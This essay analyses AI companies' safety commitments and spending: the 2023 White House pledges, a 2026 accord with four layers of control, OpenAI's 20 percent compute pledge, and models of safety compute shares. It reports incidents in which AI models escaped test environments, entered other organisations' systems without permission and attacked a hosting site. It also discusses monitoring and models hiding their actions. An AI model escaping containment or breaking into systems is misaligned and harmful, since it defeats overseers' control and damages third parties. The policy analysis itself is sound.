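In one sentence of the commitment on societal risks, companies promise "generally" to empower trust and safety teams, advance AI safety research, advance privacy and protect children. Wang and colleagues turned this sentence into four indicators, one for each item. They counted a company as advancing safety research if it produces research, or develops research tools, to implement safeguards and conduct safety evaluations.

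Twelve of the 16 companies met it. Anthropic got the point for several lines of research, including interpretability and ways of supervising more capable models. Nvidia got it for a free toolkit that helps programmers build safer chatbots, and Scale AI got it for one benchmark, a set of test questions related to weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI got it for its Preparedness Framework, a policy on managing dangerous capabilities that is not really research. The company had presumably published papers that would have qualified.

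Adobe had published research on fairness, but it did not receive the point because the scorers did not consider this safety research. Adobe might well have received the point under the wider definition that the Georgetown researchers used to count safety papers.

Every company that passed received one point, so Anthropic's whole research programme earned as much as Scale AI's benchmark. A company could halve its safety budget and keep the point as long as it still published something. The more specific promise in the red-teaming commitment, which mentions interpretability, has no indicator of its own.

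The indicator on trust and safety teams is the closest to spending, because a company had to show that its team had enough resources as well as authority. Only Google and Inflection passed, and neither had to disclose a budget. The evidence concerned authority, as both companies had made trust and safety checks part of their launch preparations and allowed their teams to use a full range of tools against malicious users.

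An article by Melissa Heikkilä in *MIT Technology Review* in 2024, a year after the first promises, provides slightly more direct evidence about investment. She asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. Wang and colleagues report that she found signs of investment in safety research, red-teaming and watermarking. But she had only the companies' brief answers, and a company that invests in safety research has not necessarily increased its investment.

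### Undisclosed work and work the companies would have done anyway

A score of zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company did nothing. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything. Salesforce, for instance, disclosed 19 internal red-teaming exercises, which may have covered misuse, societal risks and national security, but it got no point for them because it did not show that they did.

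Scores can also be too generous, because the researchers credited helpful steps even when a company was also doing something that undermined those steps. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers also had to take published documents at face value, so a company could earn points for a procedure that its staff ignore.

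It is harder still to tell whether the promises changed anything. All 16 companies described what their models can do, but a company that wants to sell a model would do that anyway. Salesforce got its point for protecting children because of its role in a task force, but the source the researchers cite for that role is from 2019, four years before Salesforce signed. The automated search looked for what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, about six months before the first companies signed.

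The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that works on frontier AI safety, took the top six places and averaged 74 percent, against 41 percent for the other ten companies. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 percent and the September group 45 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish documents before the cut-off, so Wang and colleagues suspect the promises fitted the first group's existing business better. If they are right, much of the gap between the groups existed before anyone signed.

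To estimate the pledge's effect, researchers would need scores from before the signing and from similar companies that did not sign. Suppose signatories' scores had risen from 30 to 53 percent while those of comparable non-signatories rose from 30 to 45 percent. Industry-wide changes would probably account for 15 of the signatories' 23 points, leaving 8 for the pledge. Wang and colleagues measured the signatories only once, at the end. Even with more data, the comparison would be difficult because so many of the leading American developers signed.

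Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did for each promise and what they changed because of it. Anthropic already has a web page that matches its commitments to its actions. Such reports would be useful but not sufficient, since companies tend to rate their own performance generously. Meta, for example, claimed to have kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, which Wang and colleagues had already counted as public reporting.

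### Four layers of control

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. On the same day, he ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The title therefore does not imply that the accord covers only AI that surpasses humans.

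Five of the accord's six signatories had also signed the 2023 commitments, and their scores in the Wang study ranged from 50 percent for Nvidia to 83 percent for OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI is the only new signatory. Amazon and Microsoft, both in the first group to sign in 2023, did not sign the accord.

The accord followed several incidents in which models got out of control during testing. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. In June the president had ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release. In *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring saw the accord as a move in the opposite direction, towards what the president called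 "self-policing".

Each company agreed to four layers of control:

1. Technical controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, especially for cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models do not hack into systems or enter them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
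3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Suppose a model escapes from a test environment and starts probing a hospital's network. The monitoring should detect this and let staff stop it. The internal team should find out how the model escaped, and the auditor should judge whether the fix works. The directors should hear about the incident even if managers would prefer not to tell them.

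The companies also agreed to meet and establish common standards. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the provisions at length, and none of them includes a penalty or requires a company to publish an audit. If an auditor finds that a company's controls don't work, the finding must go to the board committee but need not be made public. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements.

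None of these provisions sets a level of spending either, whether in money, staff or compute. Monitoring models and paying auditors both count as safety spending, but the sums could be small. If Anthropic met all four layers for $50 million a year, that would be less than 0.3 percent of its annual compute bill at the rate it was spending in the first half of 2026.

The accord calls for less research than the 2023 commitments did. None of its four layers involves alignment or interpretability research, so a company could comply fully while cutting its research teams. A developer may need new research to monitor its models well, especially if they learn to hide what they are doing. But the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended, so a weak control that works as designed could pass.

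### The accord against the lessons of 2023

Wang and colleagues ended their study by recommending that the next set of commitments be precise, suit the companies that make them, and let the public check whether the companies have kept them.

A commitment is precise if it states a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company has reached it. The accord sets specific goals in places. If a company's model breaks into another organisation's computers, almost anyone would recognise that the controls failed. It is much harder to judge whether internal controls are "robust". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names neither a common auditor nor a single testing method, and leaves the companies to work out standards together. Until they do, two auditors could reach different verdicts on the same controls, and a company could choose the more lenient auditor.

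The 2026 accord suits its signatories better than the 2023 pledge suited its own, mostly because it has fewer. In 2023 the White House asked companies that largely do not develop models to protect model weights. The accord's signatories are all closely involved in frontier AI, but Nvidia, which is mainly a chip maker, has the same obligations as OpenAI. Wang and colleagues would have preferred different promises for companies in different positions, as in a 2024 White House pledge on sexual abuse imagery that gave Meta and Microsoft separate tasks.

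The accord improves on the 2023 commitments most in how compliance is checked, but this is also where it falls furthest short of the advice. An independent auditor can look at internal records that Wang and colleagues never saw, so it would be harder for a company to claim success on its own word. Anthropic and OpenAI had separately pledged to host outside evaluators. But Wang and colleagues asked for public verification, and under the accord the auditor works with the company and reports to its board. If they repeated their study on the accord, they could easily record which companies had hired an auditor and appointed a committee, but they could not tell which companies' controls worked unless the companies chose to publish the findings.

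Private findings may still have some effect. A director who receives a written report that a control has failed may find it hard to do nothing, and employees who know about the report can put pressure on managers. The effect depends on how independent the auditor and the directors are, and the accord includes no test of their independence.

### Arguments for and against self-policing

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that the companies wanted to give the public and their customers confidence that the technology works as intended. He described the accord as "a start" that the whole industry could accept (The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026)). Google's Sundar Pichai called the moment "historic and consequential". The administration had its own reasons for supporting the accord. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive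 order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump has argued that the United States cannot let China take the lead.

Wang and colleagues criticize voluntary measures but also give some of the better arguments for them. Companies can try different methods, pursue more useful goals than minimizing legal risk, and follow one approach in several countries. These advantages matter when nobody knows the best way to contain a model that can hack. A law that prescribed one kind of test environment might soon be out of date. An agreement also takes effect faster than a law, and the signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The accord could therefore let companies try out rules that Congress later makes compulsory.

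Critics reply that a company faces no penalty if it claims to take part and does nothing, does only part of what it promised, or does the work in a way nobody can check. Wang and colleagues add that a public promise can create the illusion of significant action when nothing has changed. Even a willing company may struggle if it depends on suppliers or partners that have made no commitments. David Robinson likewise remarked that the accord is no substitute for hard law.

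The 2023 record gives the critics some support. More than 15 months after 15 companies had promised to protect their model weights, most had published no measures for doing so. A commitment can leave the method open and still state the goal and the evidence required, so flexibility doesn't explain the lack of published measures. The vague wording of the pledges made things easier for the companies but did little to help experimentation.

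The accord's value depends on what would have happened without it. If Congress would otherwise have passed a law requiring audits, a voluntary agreement that reduces the pressure for one could do more harm than good. But such a law would probably have needed enough votes to override a veto, so at the federal level the realistic alternative in September 2026 was no agreement, and even an audit that only directors read is better than that.

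State law weakens this defence a little. Illinois had already passed its audit requirement for large developers, so a developer subject to that law would need an auditor with or without the accord. For such a company, the accord mainly adds the board committee, the deadlines that followed, and the promise to control models during training as well as in use.

### Follow-up since October 2026

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy and keep the United States in the lead. He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it (iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*). According to Crowell & Moring, it will consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. The force's report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due within 120 days, around the beginning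 of February 2027.

Administration officials met the signatories on 3 December to discuss carrying out the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes a White House statement with the first deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company should have formed its internal team and hired an external auditor. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for its internal controls. The companies also "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance, a weaker promise than the others.

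The companies agreed only to announce "a roadmap and timeline" for the technical controls themselves by 31 December, according to the same White House statement, as quoted by the Russian state news agency Sputnik in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). These controls would have to catch the model probing the hospital's network. The companies gave no date in the statement for having them in place.

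The deadlines make the accord more precise than it was in September. From January, journalists and legislators can ask each company who its auditor is, and a company that has none will have missed an agreed date. But the order of the steps is awkward, because companies must hire their auditors a month before they must set minimum standards. An auditor who starts work promptly may have only the company's own plans to measure the controls against. The need for a hiring deadline also suggests that, two months after signing, at least some companies had not hired auditors.

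At least one signatory, Anthropic, increased its safety spending during this period, announcing its latest transfer of technical staff to safety work three days before the December meeting. The accord includes monitoring, so it may have contributed to the decision. But it sets no staffing level that would have required the transfer, and Anthropic had moved technical staff to safety work before.

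## Targets set as a share of compute or research budgets

Neither White House agreement set a level of spending, so nobody could judge whether a signatory had spent enough. A percentage target could give outsiders a number to compare with a company's spending. OpenAI set itself one in July 2023, the month of the first White House commitments. Bengio and colleagues proposed one for the whole field in 2024. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, included minimum shares in a plan to slow AI development. A percentage target must specify what it is a percentage of, but OpenAI never made that clear.

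### OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent

OpenAI announced a new research team in *Introducing Superalignment*, a post of 5 July 2023. The company promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and OpenAI's chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment.

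OpenAI offered compute because the research plan required a lot of it to train and run models. The team wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on a very large scale. The team planned to use AI models to help judge work that people can't judge unaided, and to search automatically for bad behaviour and its causes inside a model. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to check whether its tests caught them.

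OpenAI called the Superalignment team its main bet but expected many other teams to contribute, so the post was not a promise of the whole 20 percent to that team. The team's work was in addition to existing efforts to make current products such as ChatGPT safer, which suggests that ordinary product safety would not count towards the 20 percent.

### What the team received

For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) interviewed half a dozen people who knew the team's work. All of them said the team never got close to 20 percent of the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team had an ordinary compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. It could ask for extra chips between budget meetings, but executives routinely refused. The team still published experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said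 the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

A New Yorker investigation, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, later reported the size of the shortfall. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said it received between 1 and 2 percent of OpenAI's compute. A researcher on the team said most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. Team members believed OpenAI was saving the better hardware for profitable work, which the company disputes.

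Most of these sources were anonymous, and the two groups may overlap. Kahn's sources feared losing their jobs or their shares. But when Leike resigned, he wrote under his own name that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and OpenAI did not give Kahn a competing figure. The evidence that the team got far less than 20 percent is fairly strong, though the exact share is less certain.

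The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five told Kahn that it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Altman returned within days. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its chips. Another source said the problems had been there from the start. The New Yorker's account fits this second version better. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she reportedly told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. In both versions, the team's leaders had to compete internally for compute, just as they would have without a pledge.

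Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI in May 2024, ten months after the pledge. The company then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work.

### OpenAI's response

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied publicly to Leike, thanking him and saying the company needed to keep strengthening its safety work to match each new model. As Kahn describes it, they planned to emphasize testing models under development much more than theoretical ways of making later, more powerful ones safe. Less than ten days after dissolving the team, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee with 90 days to make recommendations, Fortune (2024) reported. OpenAI said in the same announcement that it was already training its next frontier model.

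That summer, five US senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the pledge and, if not, what percentage it was giving to safety, according to the letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, answered that the company would keep its promise over multiple years, as reported in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). He added that the commitment had always covered safety efforts across OpenAI rather than a single team. He did not give a current percentage in his answer on the pledge.

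Kwon was right that the 2023 post expected several teams to take part. But the post was about aligning superintelligence, while his letter covered AI safety in general. If work on today's products counts, OpenAI could meet much of the target with things it would do anyway, such as training ChatGPT to refuse dangerous requests.

It is too early to say that OpenAI broke the pledge as written, because the four years end in July 2027, but the team clearly did not get what its members expected. Leike told The New Yorker that the promise was "a pretty effective retention tool", so it helped OpenAI keep researchers before the company had supplied most of the compute. The shortfall later led to departures and bad publicity. It is unknown whether OpenAI's total safety spending rose, since the company published neither a starting figure nor a later one.

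OpenAI has made no later commitment to a share of its total compute. In August 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, OpenAI described a new system that monitors what models do while they use tools, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI estimated that this monitoring adds about 20 percent to the compute used for the inference it covers, where inference means running a model rather than updating its weights. Constantin (2026) put that figure in a headline, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, where a reader could easily mistake it for the old pledge. If monitored inference made up a tenth of OpenAI's compute, the monitoring would add only 2 percent to the total. OpenAI also promised to invest aggressively in alignment research but gave no amount.

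The compute used for monitoring has one advantage over the 2023 pledge, which is that it grows automatically. If OpenAI runs twice as much monitored inference, it has to use about twice as much compute for monitoring.

### The base of the percentage

The 2023 pledge set aside a share of the compute OpenAI had "secured to date", which is a fixed quantity, and the company's computing capacity has grown quickly since. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI disclosed that it used 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2023 and 0.6 gigawatts a year later. Its computing power probably grew somewhat more than threefold, because newer chips do more work per watt.

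If the fleet kept tripling every year, a fixed amount of compute that started as 20 percent of it would fall to 6.7 percent after one year, 2.2 percent after two and 0.7 percent after three. Growth may be faster at other companies. Anthropic's spending on compute is quadrupling every year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. The table shows how the share falls at three rates of growth.

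| Years after the pledge | Fleet doubles each year | Fleet triples each year | Fleet quadruples each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 10% | 6.7% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

The phrase "over the next four years" is also ambiguous. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team how to calculate its share. The promise could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent for three years with most of the compute arriving in the fourth.

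Suppose OpenAI's fleet could do 100 units of work in the first year, then 300, 900 and 2,700, for a total of 4,000. If the pledge meant a fifth of whatever OpenAI had each year, safety would get 800 units. If it meant a fifth of the original fleet for all four years, safety would get 80 units, or 2 percent of the total. If it meant 5 percent of the original fleet each year, safety would get 20 units, or 0.5 percent. The first reading gives safety 40 times as much compute as the last. Under the second, a company could give safety no compute for three years and still deliver the 80 units with 3 percent of its fourth-year compute.

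The reported 1 to 2 percent is ambiguous in the same way. It may refer to the fleet in May 2024, which would have been about 2.5 times as large as when OpenAI made the pledge if it had been growing at the 2024 rate. In that case, the team would have been using 2.5 to 5 percent of the July 2023 base. That is far below 20 percent, but the top of the range would match the pace of 5 percent a year.

Even the base from which the share is calculated is unclear. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* explains that the company has to commit to compute years in advance. Compute "secured" by July 2023 may therefore have included capacity that suppliers had not yet delivered, which would make the base larger than the compute OpenAI was running at the time.

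These details soon dropped out of public discussion. The senators asked about 20 percent of OpenAI's computing resources, and BNN Bloomberg described the promise the same way. A reader in 2024 could reasonably have thought that a fifth of all OpenAI's compute was going to safety, an impression that OpenAI benefited from and did little to correct.

A small share of a large company's compute can still be a lot of chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* converts OpenAI's disclosed capacity into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, the H100 being a widely used Nvidia chip. Even 0.7 percent of that is about 12,000 chips, or nearly 500 for each of 25 researchers. Whether this is enough depends on the research. Developing a new way to read a model's internal workings might take a fixed number of experiments, however fast the company grows. But tests on the newest models take more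 compute as the models grow, so a team with a fixed number of chips could run fewer and fewer of them.

### A third of research budgets

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", a 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues, calls for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. They argued that companies were moving towards systems that act on their own while safety research lagged behind. The target is a share of current spending, so it grows with the budget. At one third, safety gets half as much as everything else, and a company that doubles its capability research has to double its safety research as well.

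Devoting a third of the compute Anthropic used for training, research and internal purposes in the first half of 2026 to safety would have cost about $2 billion, excluding salaries. At that rate, the company alone would spend more on safety compute in a year than the US government spends on all AI research.

A company probably could not spend so much well at short notice. Experienced safety researchers are scarce, and a lab that gave them five times as much compute overnight would probably waste some of it. Phasing in the target over several years would address this problem, but it would leave less time for the research to be useful if AI progresses quickly.

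Nobody has shown that a third is enough or that a quarter is too little. A rough target can still be useful if it is far enough above current practice to make clear that spending should rise. It also gives employees and legislators a benchmark for judging a company, much as NATO's spending guideline does for its members.

A bigger difficulty is defining what counts as safety and what counts as research. "Safety and ethical use" covers work on bias and privacy as well as on catastrophic risks, so a company could reach a third without doing more about the dangers in the paper's title. It could also count work that makes products more reliable as safety research, or shrink its research budget, for example by moving the engineers who improve its chatbot to the product budget. A company with $900 million of capability research and $100 million of safety research would need to spend another $350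 million on safety to reach a third. If it reclassified $700 million of its capability research as product development, it would reach a third without spending any more on safety.

### Minimum compute shares

The AI Futures Project's proposal would make that last trick harder because it covers more of what a company does. As Gan summarises it, developers would have to devote minimum shares of their compute to serving customers and to transparent safety research. The plan would also limit which model a company may use for its research and set a monthly ceiling on risk.

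Setting minimums for two of the three main uses of compute also sets a maximum for the third. If at least half of a company's compute had to go to customers and at least a fifth to safety, capability research could use at most 30 percent. A minimum for safety alone would not set this limit, because the company could take all the extra compute for safety from customers.

Growth in compute weakens this limit too. Suppose a company whose compute doubles every six months cuts the share it uses for capability research from 50 to 30 percent. Within five months, it would be using as much compute for that research as before the cut. The research would then be no slower than before, though still slower than it would have been without the cut. This may be one reason to set a ceiling on risk as well.

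A regulator would also have to decide whose compute to count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their hardware, whereas Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs belong to parent companies that own enormous numbers of chips. If the minimum share applied to all of Google's chips, it would include many that have nothing to do with frontier models. If it applied only to DeepMind's, Google could change the total by moving chips or projects into or out of DeepMind.

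Requiring the safety research to be transparent should make it harder to relabel capability research as safety research, because outside researchers could examine the work and object. Transparency cannot settle cases where the work is both. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project itself accepts that legitimate safety research can advance capabilities.

### Customers or capability research

A minimum share for safety does not specify whether the compute should come from capability research or from customers. The November 2026 version of Gan's model compares these two sources. It follows one developer through a "takeoff period" that begins with AI able to automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months. The model assumes that the developer starts with 50 percent of its compute going to capability research,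 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. For comparison, Anthropic has reported that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026.

The risk figures are assumptions too. Gan uses a 75 percent probability that people lose control of AI during an unrestrained takeoff, a figure taken from the AI Futures Project's worked example. Gan treats this as the upper end of a range and repeats the main calculations with 25 percent. The calculations show what would follow if the assumptions were true, not how likely a catastrophe is.

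Safety research builds up knowledge, and knowledge reduces every later hazard. The speed of learning, compared with its speed at the original 5 percent share, is

y = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(s/5),

where s is the percentage of compute that goes to safety. Half of the learning happens without any dedicated compute, for example because a company learns from watching its released models. The other half has diminishing returns. Doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent makes learning about a fifth faster, and quadrupling it to 20 percent makes learning one and a half times as fast.

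Gan chose the remaining constant so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent, which is also a judgment from the worked example. A year of learning at the original share therefore reduces every later hazard by almost two-thirds. If safety research is less productive than that, all the policies in the model would have smaller benefits.

Taking the extra compute from capability research gives safety researchers more time, but it also exposes the company for more months to the danger of running each model it already has. In the scenario, the extra time matters more, so a unit of compute taken from capability research removes 25 percent more hazard than a unit taken from customers.

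Halving the research share delays the end of the takeoff by only about four months, from month 18 to about month 22. Research speed scales with the square root of compute, so halving the compute cuts the speed by 29 percent. The company's chip fleet also keeps growing, so a slower company has more chips when it reaches the later stages. Without that growth, the delay would be 7.5 months.

A delay also hurts customers, since they get better models later and may have to wait for compute. Once capability research is finished, its chips become free, and if customers can use all of them, their share of compute rises from 45 to 95 percent. Postponing that increase is a large loss, so in this case it is better to take the safety compute from customers straight away. If the freed chips can't serve customers, perhaps because the company built them into clusters suited only to training, customers lose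 much less from a delay, and capability research should contribute too. The threshold is a customer share of 63.5 percent after the takeoff, below which capability research should contribute.

Whether safety compute should come from research or from customers also depends on how much compute research already uses. When research's share is very large, a small cut causes little delay. Gan finds that above a research share of 64 percent, taking compute from research is cheaper than taking it from customers, even if customers could use every chip freed from research. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers, and Gan concludes that Anthropic should take extra safety compute from capability research.

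That conclusion is plausible but less secure than it would be at 73 percent. At least 66 percent went to training, research and internal use, which is barely above the threshold and presumably includes safety research. If capability research alone takes 62 percent, the case for taking the compute from customers holds again, provided the freed chips are usable.

### Why early spending does more

Gan then asks how much risk a developer could remove if its customers lost at most 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff, or about two months' worth. If the safety share is constant over time, the developer can raise it from 5 to 14.8 percent within that limit, taking the whole increase from customers. Moving more of the safety spending to the early months reduces the risk further for the same loss of services.

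| Use of compute | If the risk at full speed is 75% | If the risk at full speed is 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent for safety throughout | 75% | 25% |
| 14.8 percent for safety throughout (calculated from Gan's equations) | 58% | 16% |
| Same cost to customers, with more safety spending early | 51% | 14% |

Early safety spending does more because its findings remain useful throughout later development. A safety method discovered in month 2 protects 16 months of development, compared with only two months for one discovered in month 16. Early research also comes before nearly all of the danger. Gan places three-quarters of the danger in the second half of capability development, which takes only about the last three months at full speed.

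Early spending also takes less away from customers in this model, because Gan assumes that learning depends on safety's share of compute, whatever the size of the fleet. Compute doubles every six months, so 5 percent in the first month is half as many chips as 5 percent in the seventh, but it produces the same amount of learning. Customers give up fewer chips, and the models they miss out on are weaker. If learning depended on the number of chips instead, a company would learn less from spending early and have more reason to wait for a bigger fleet.

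A pledge like OpenAI's, with four years to use the compute and no schedule, allows a developer to leave its safety compute until the fourth year. The developer could then reach the promised total but miss most of the benefit, because it would learn the results only after building the models that the research was supposed to protect.

Gan also considers a regulator that must choose a fixed share before knowing how productive safety research will be. In most of the cases tested, fixing the share early works almost as well as choosing it once the facts are known, which favours simple percentage targets. The exception is when safety work also speeds up capability research. This speed-up changes how much a given share costs customers, so learning about it changes which shares the regulator can set while keeping that cost acceptable.

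All of this assumes that a regulator can see how the company uses its compute and can enforce the split. The model also assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff ends. It includes only one developer and represents competition from rivals as a rule that no capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

### How competition offsets a higher safety share

The result changes when rivals react to one another. In the companion paper on competing developers, Gan sets a safety share of 25 percent for each of three racing companies and lets them choose their own speed. The risk falls from 75.0 to 53.6 percent. If capability research stayed at 50 percent, the safety share would be a third of all research compute, the same fraction that Bengio and colleagues asked for.

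The risk would fall further if the companies did not speed up. Gan's equations imply a risk of about 46 percent if each company keeps capability research at half of its compute, and 53.6 percent if each raises it to 75 percent, which is all that remains after the safety share. In the second case, the takeoff lasts about 16 months instead of 18. Speeding up cancels roughly a quarter of the reduction in risk that the safety share would otherwise bring.

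Better safety research leads companies to speed up. Each company weighs the commercial cost of waiting another month against how much the wait would reduce the danger. When safety research has already reduced the danger, another month removes less of it, so waiting is no longer worth the risk of losing the lead.

The offset would probably be smaller in practice than in the model. The model's companies care about winning, how soon the prize arrives and avoiding a disaster, but they gain nothing from serving customers during the race, so they are willing to leave customers with no compute. A real developer needs revenue to pay for its chips and would stop well short of that. Some offset still seems likely, because a company that feels safer has less reason to wait.

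The size of the offset depends partly on what the target is a share of. If a company raises capability research from 50 to 75 percent of its total compute, it can still meet a minimum of 25 percent for safety, but safety falls from a third of its research compute to a quarter. A target of a third of research spending would prevent this. The company could still go faster, but it would have to add one unit of safety compute for every two it added to capability research. In Gan's scenario, a common limit on capability research reduces risk far more than either kind of target. If the three companies chose one research share together, the takeoff would last 69 months and the risk would fall to 4.1 percent.

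## The Seoul commitments and the company safety frameworks that followed

In May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish a safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards, and to hold back any model that they could not make safe enough. The commitments set no budget, but a company that wanted to release a dangerous model would have to pay for its safeguards first. A spending target such as 20 percent, by contrast, specifies how much a developer should spend on safety but not what the spending must achieve.

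### What the companies promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit on 21 May. Ten of the signatories were North American: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. They repeated the eight White House promises of 2023 almost item by item and added new ones under three outcomes, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in full:

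1. Companies manage their risks. They set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how they will stay below them, and do not develop or deploy a model at all if they can't. They also "continually invest" in their ability to do this.
2. Companies are accountable for keeping these promises, and assign "sufficient resources" to the work.
3. Companies are open with outsiders about how they are carrying out the promises.

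"Sufficient resources" is the closest the text comes to specifying a level of spending. It means enough to meet the thresholds and safeguards that the company chose for itself, so two companies could truthfully say that their resources were sufficient while spending very different amounts. A company with very high thresholds might need only a few testers to confirm that no model has reached them. Another might need hundreds of engineers because its framework calls for defences against foreign intelligence services.

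The Seoul commitments let companies withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Each company makes that judgment itself, and an outsider would find it hard to dispute. How a developer divides its compute is among its most commercially sensitive information, so the exception could easily cover safety budgets. Companies should still give trusted actors, including their home governments, the details they can't publish, but only "as appropriate".

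### How a threshold leads to spending

*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) describes the core idea of these frameworks as evaluation-gated scaling. A developer decides in advance which capabilities would be too dangerous without extra safeguards, and tests its models for them. If a model crosses a threshold, the developer must add those safeguards or stop.

Suppose a new model would earn $200 million a month. Its safeguards would cost $50 million and take three months, or $80 million and take one month. Without a framework, the company could release the model immediately and spend nothing on safeguards. If a framework required the safeguards before release, wanting to release quickly would give the company a reason to fund safety work. It would pay the extra $30 million because releasing two months earlier would bring in $400 million.

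The same hurry gives the company a reason to decide that the model never crossed the threshold. In this example, that decision would save it $80 million in safeguards and $200 million in a month's sales, or $280 million in all. Vague wording makes that decision easier to reach. Pistillo notes that observers could reasonably disagree about what OpenAI's original framework meant by "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons.

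Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, shows each step in practice. One threshold required a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use biological or other weapons of mass destruction.

In an October 2024 entry on the policy's web page, Anthropic (2026) described the protections it was preparing. It planned to screen users' requests and Claude's answers with classifiers, which are models that detect banned content. Slower, more thorough checks would follow, and a team would respond when someone found a new way around the safeguards. To protect the model weights, it planned to require a colleague's approval for access, plant fake weights as bait for thieves, and sweep its offices for surveillance devices.

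Anthropic switched on the ASL-3 protections for the relevant models in May 2025. In the post introducing version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says it applied the safeguards even when tests left it unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. The protections took staff time to build and compute to run. The company calls the cost reasonable but gives no figure.

Anthropic says that the policy pushed it to build better classifiers. This is some of the most direct evidence that a framework can raise safety spending, although it comes from the company itself. Some other developers built similar classifiers, so Anthropic might have done part of the work without a policy. Anthropic also loosened the policy's security requirement slightly in the month it took effect. Version 2.2, dated 14 May 2025, excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats Anthropic had to protect against, while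 the previous version had excluded only those working for a foreign state.

### Which companies published a framework

The Seoul signatories had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their frameworks. METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, found that by December 2025, 20 companies had signed and 12 had published a policy (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). The 12 include ten of the original 16 signatories. IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai had still not published one ten months after the deadline.

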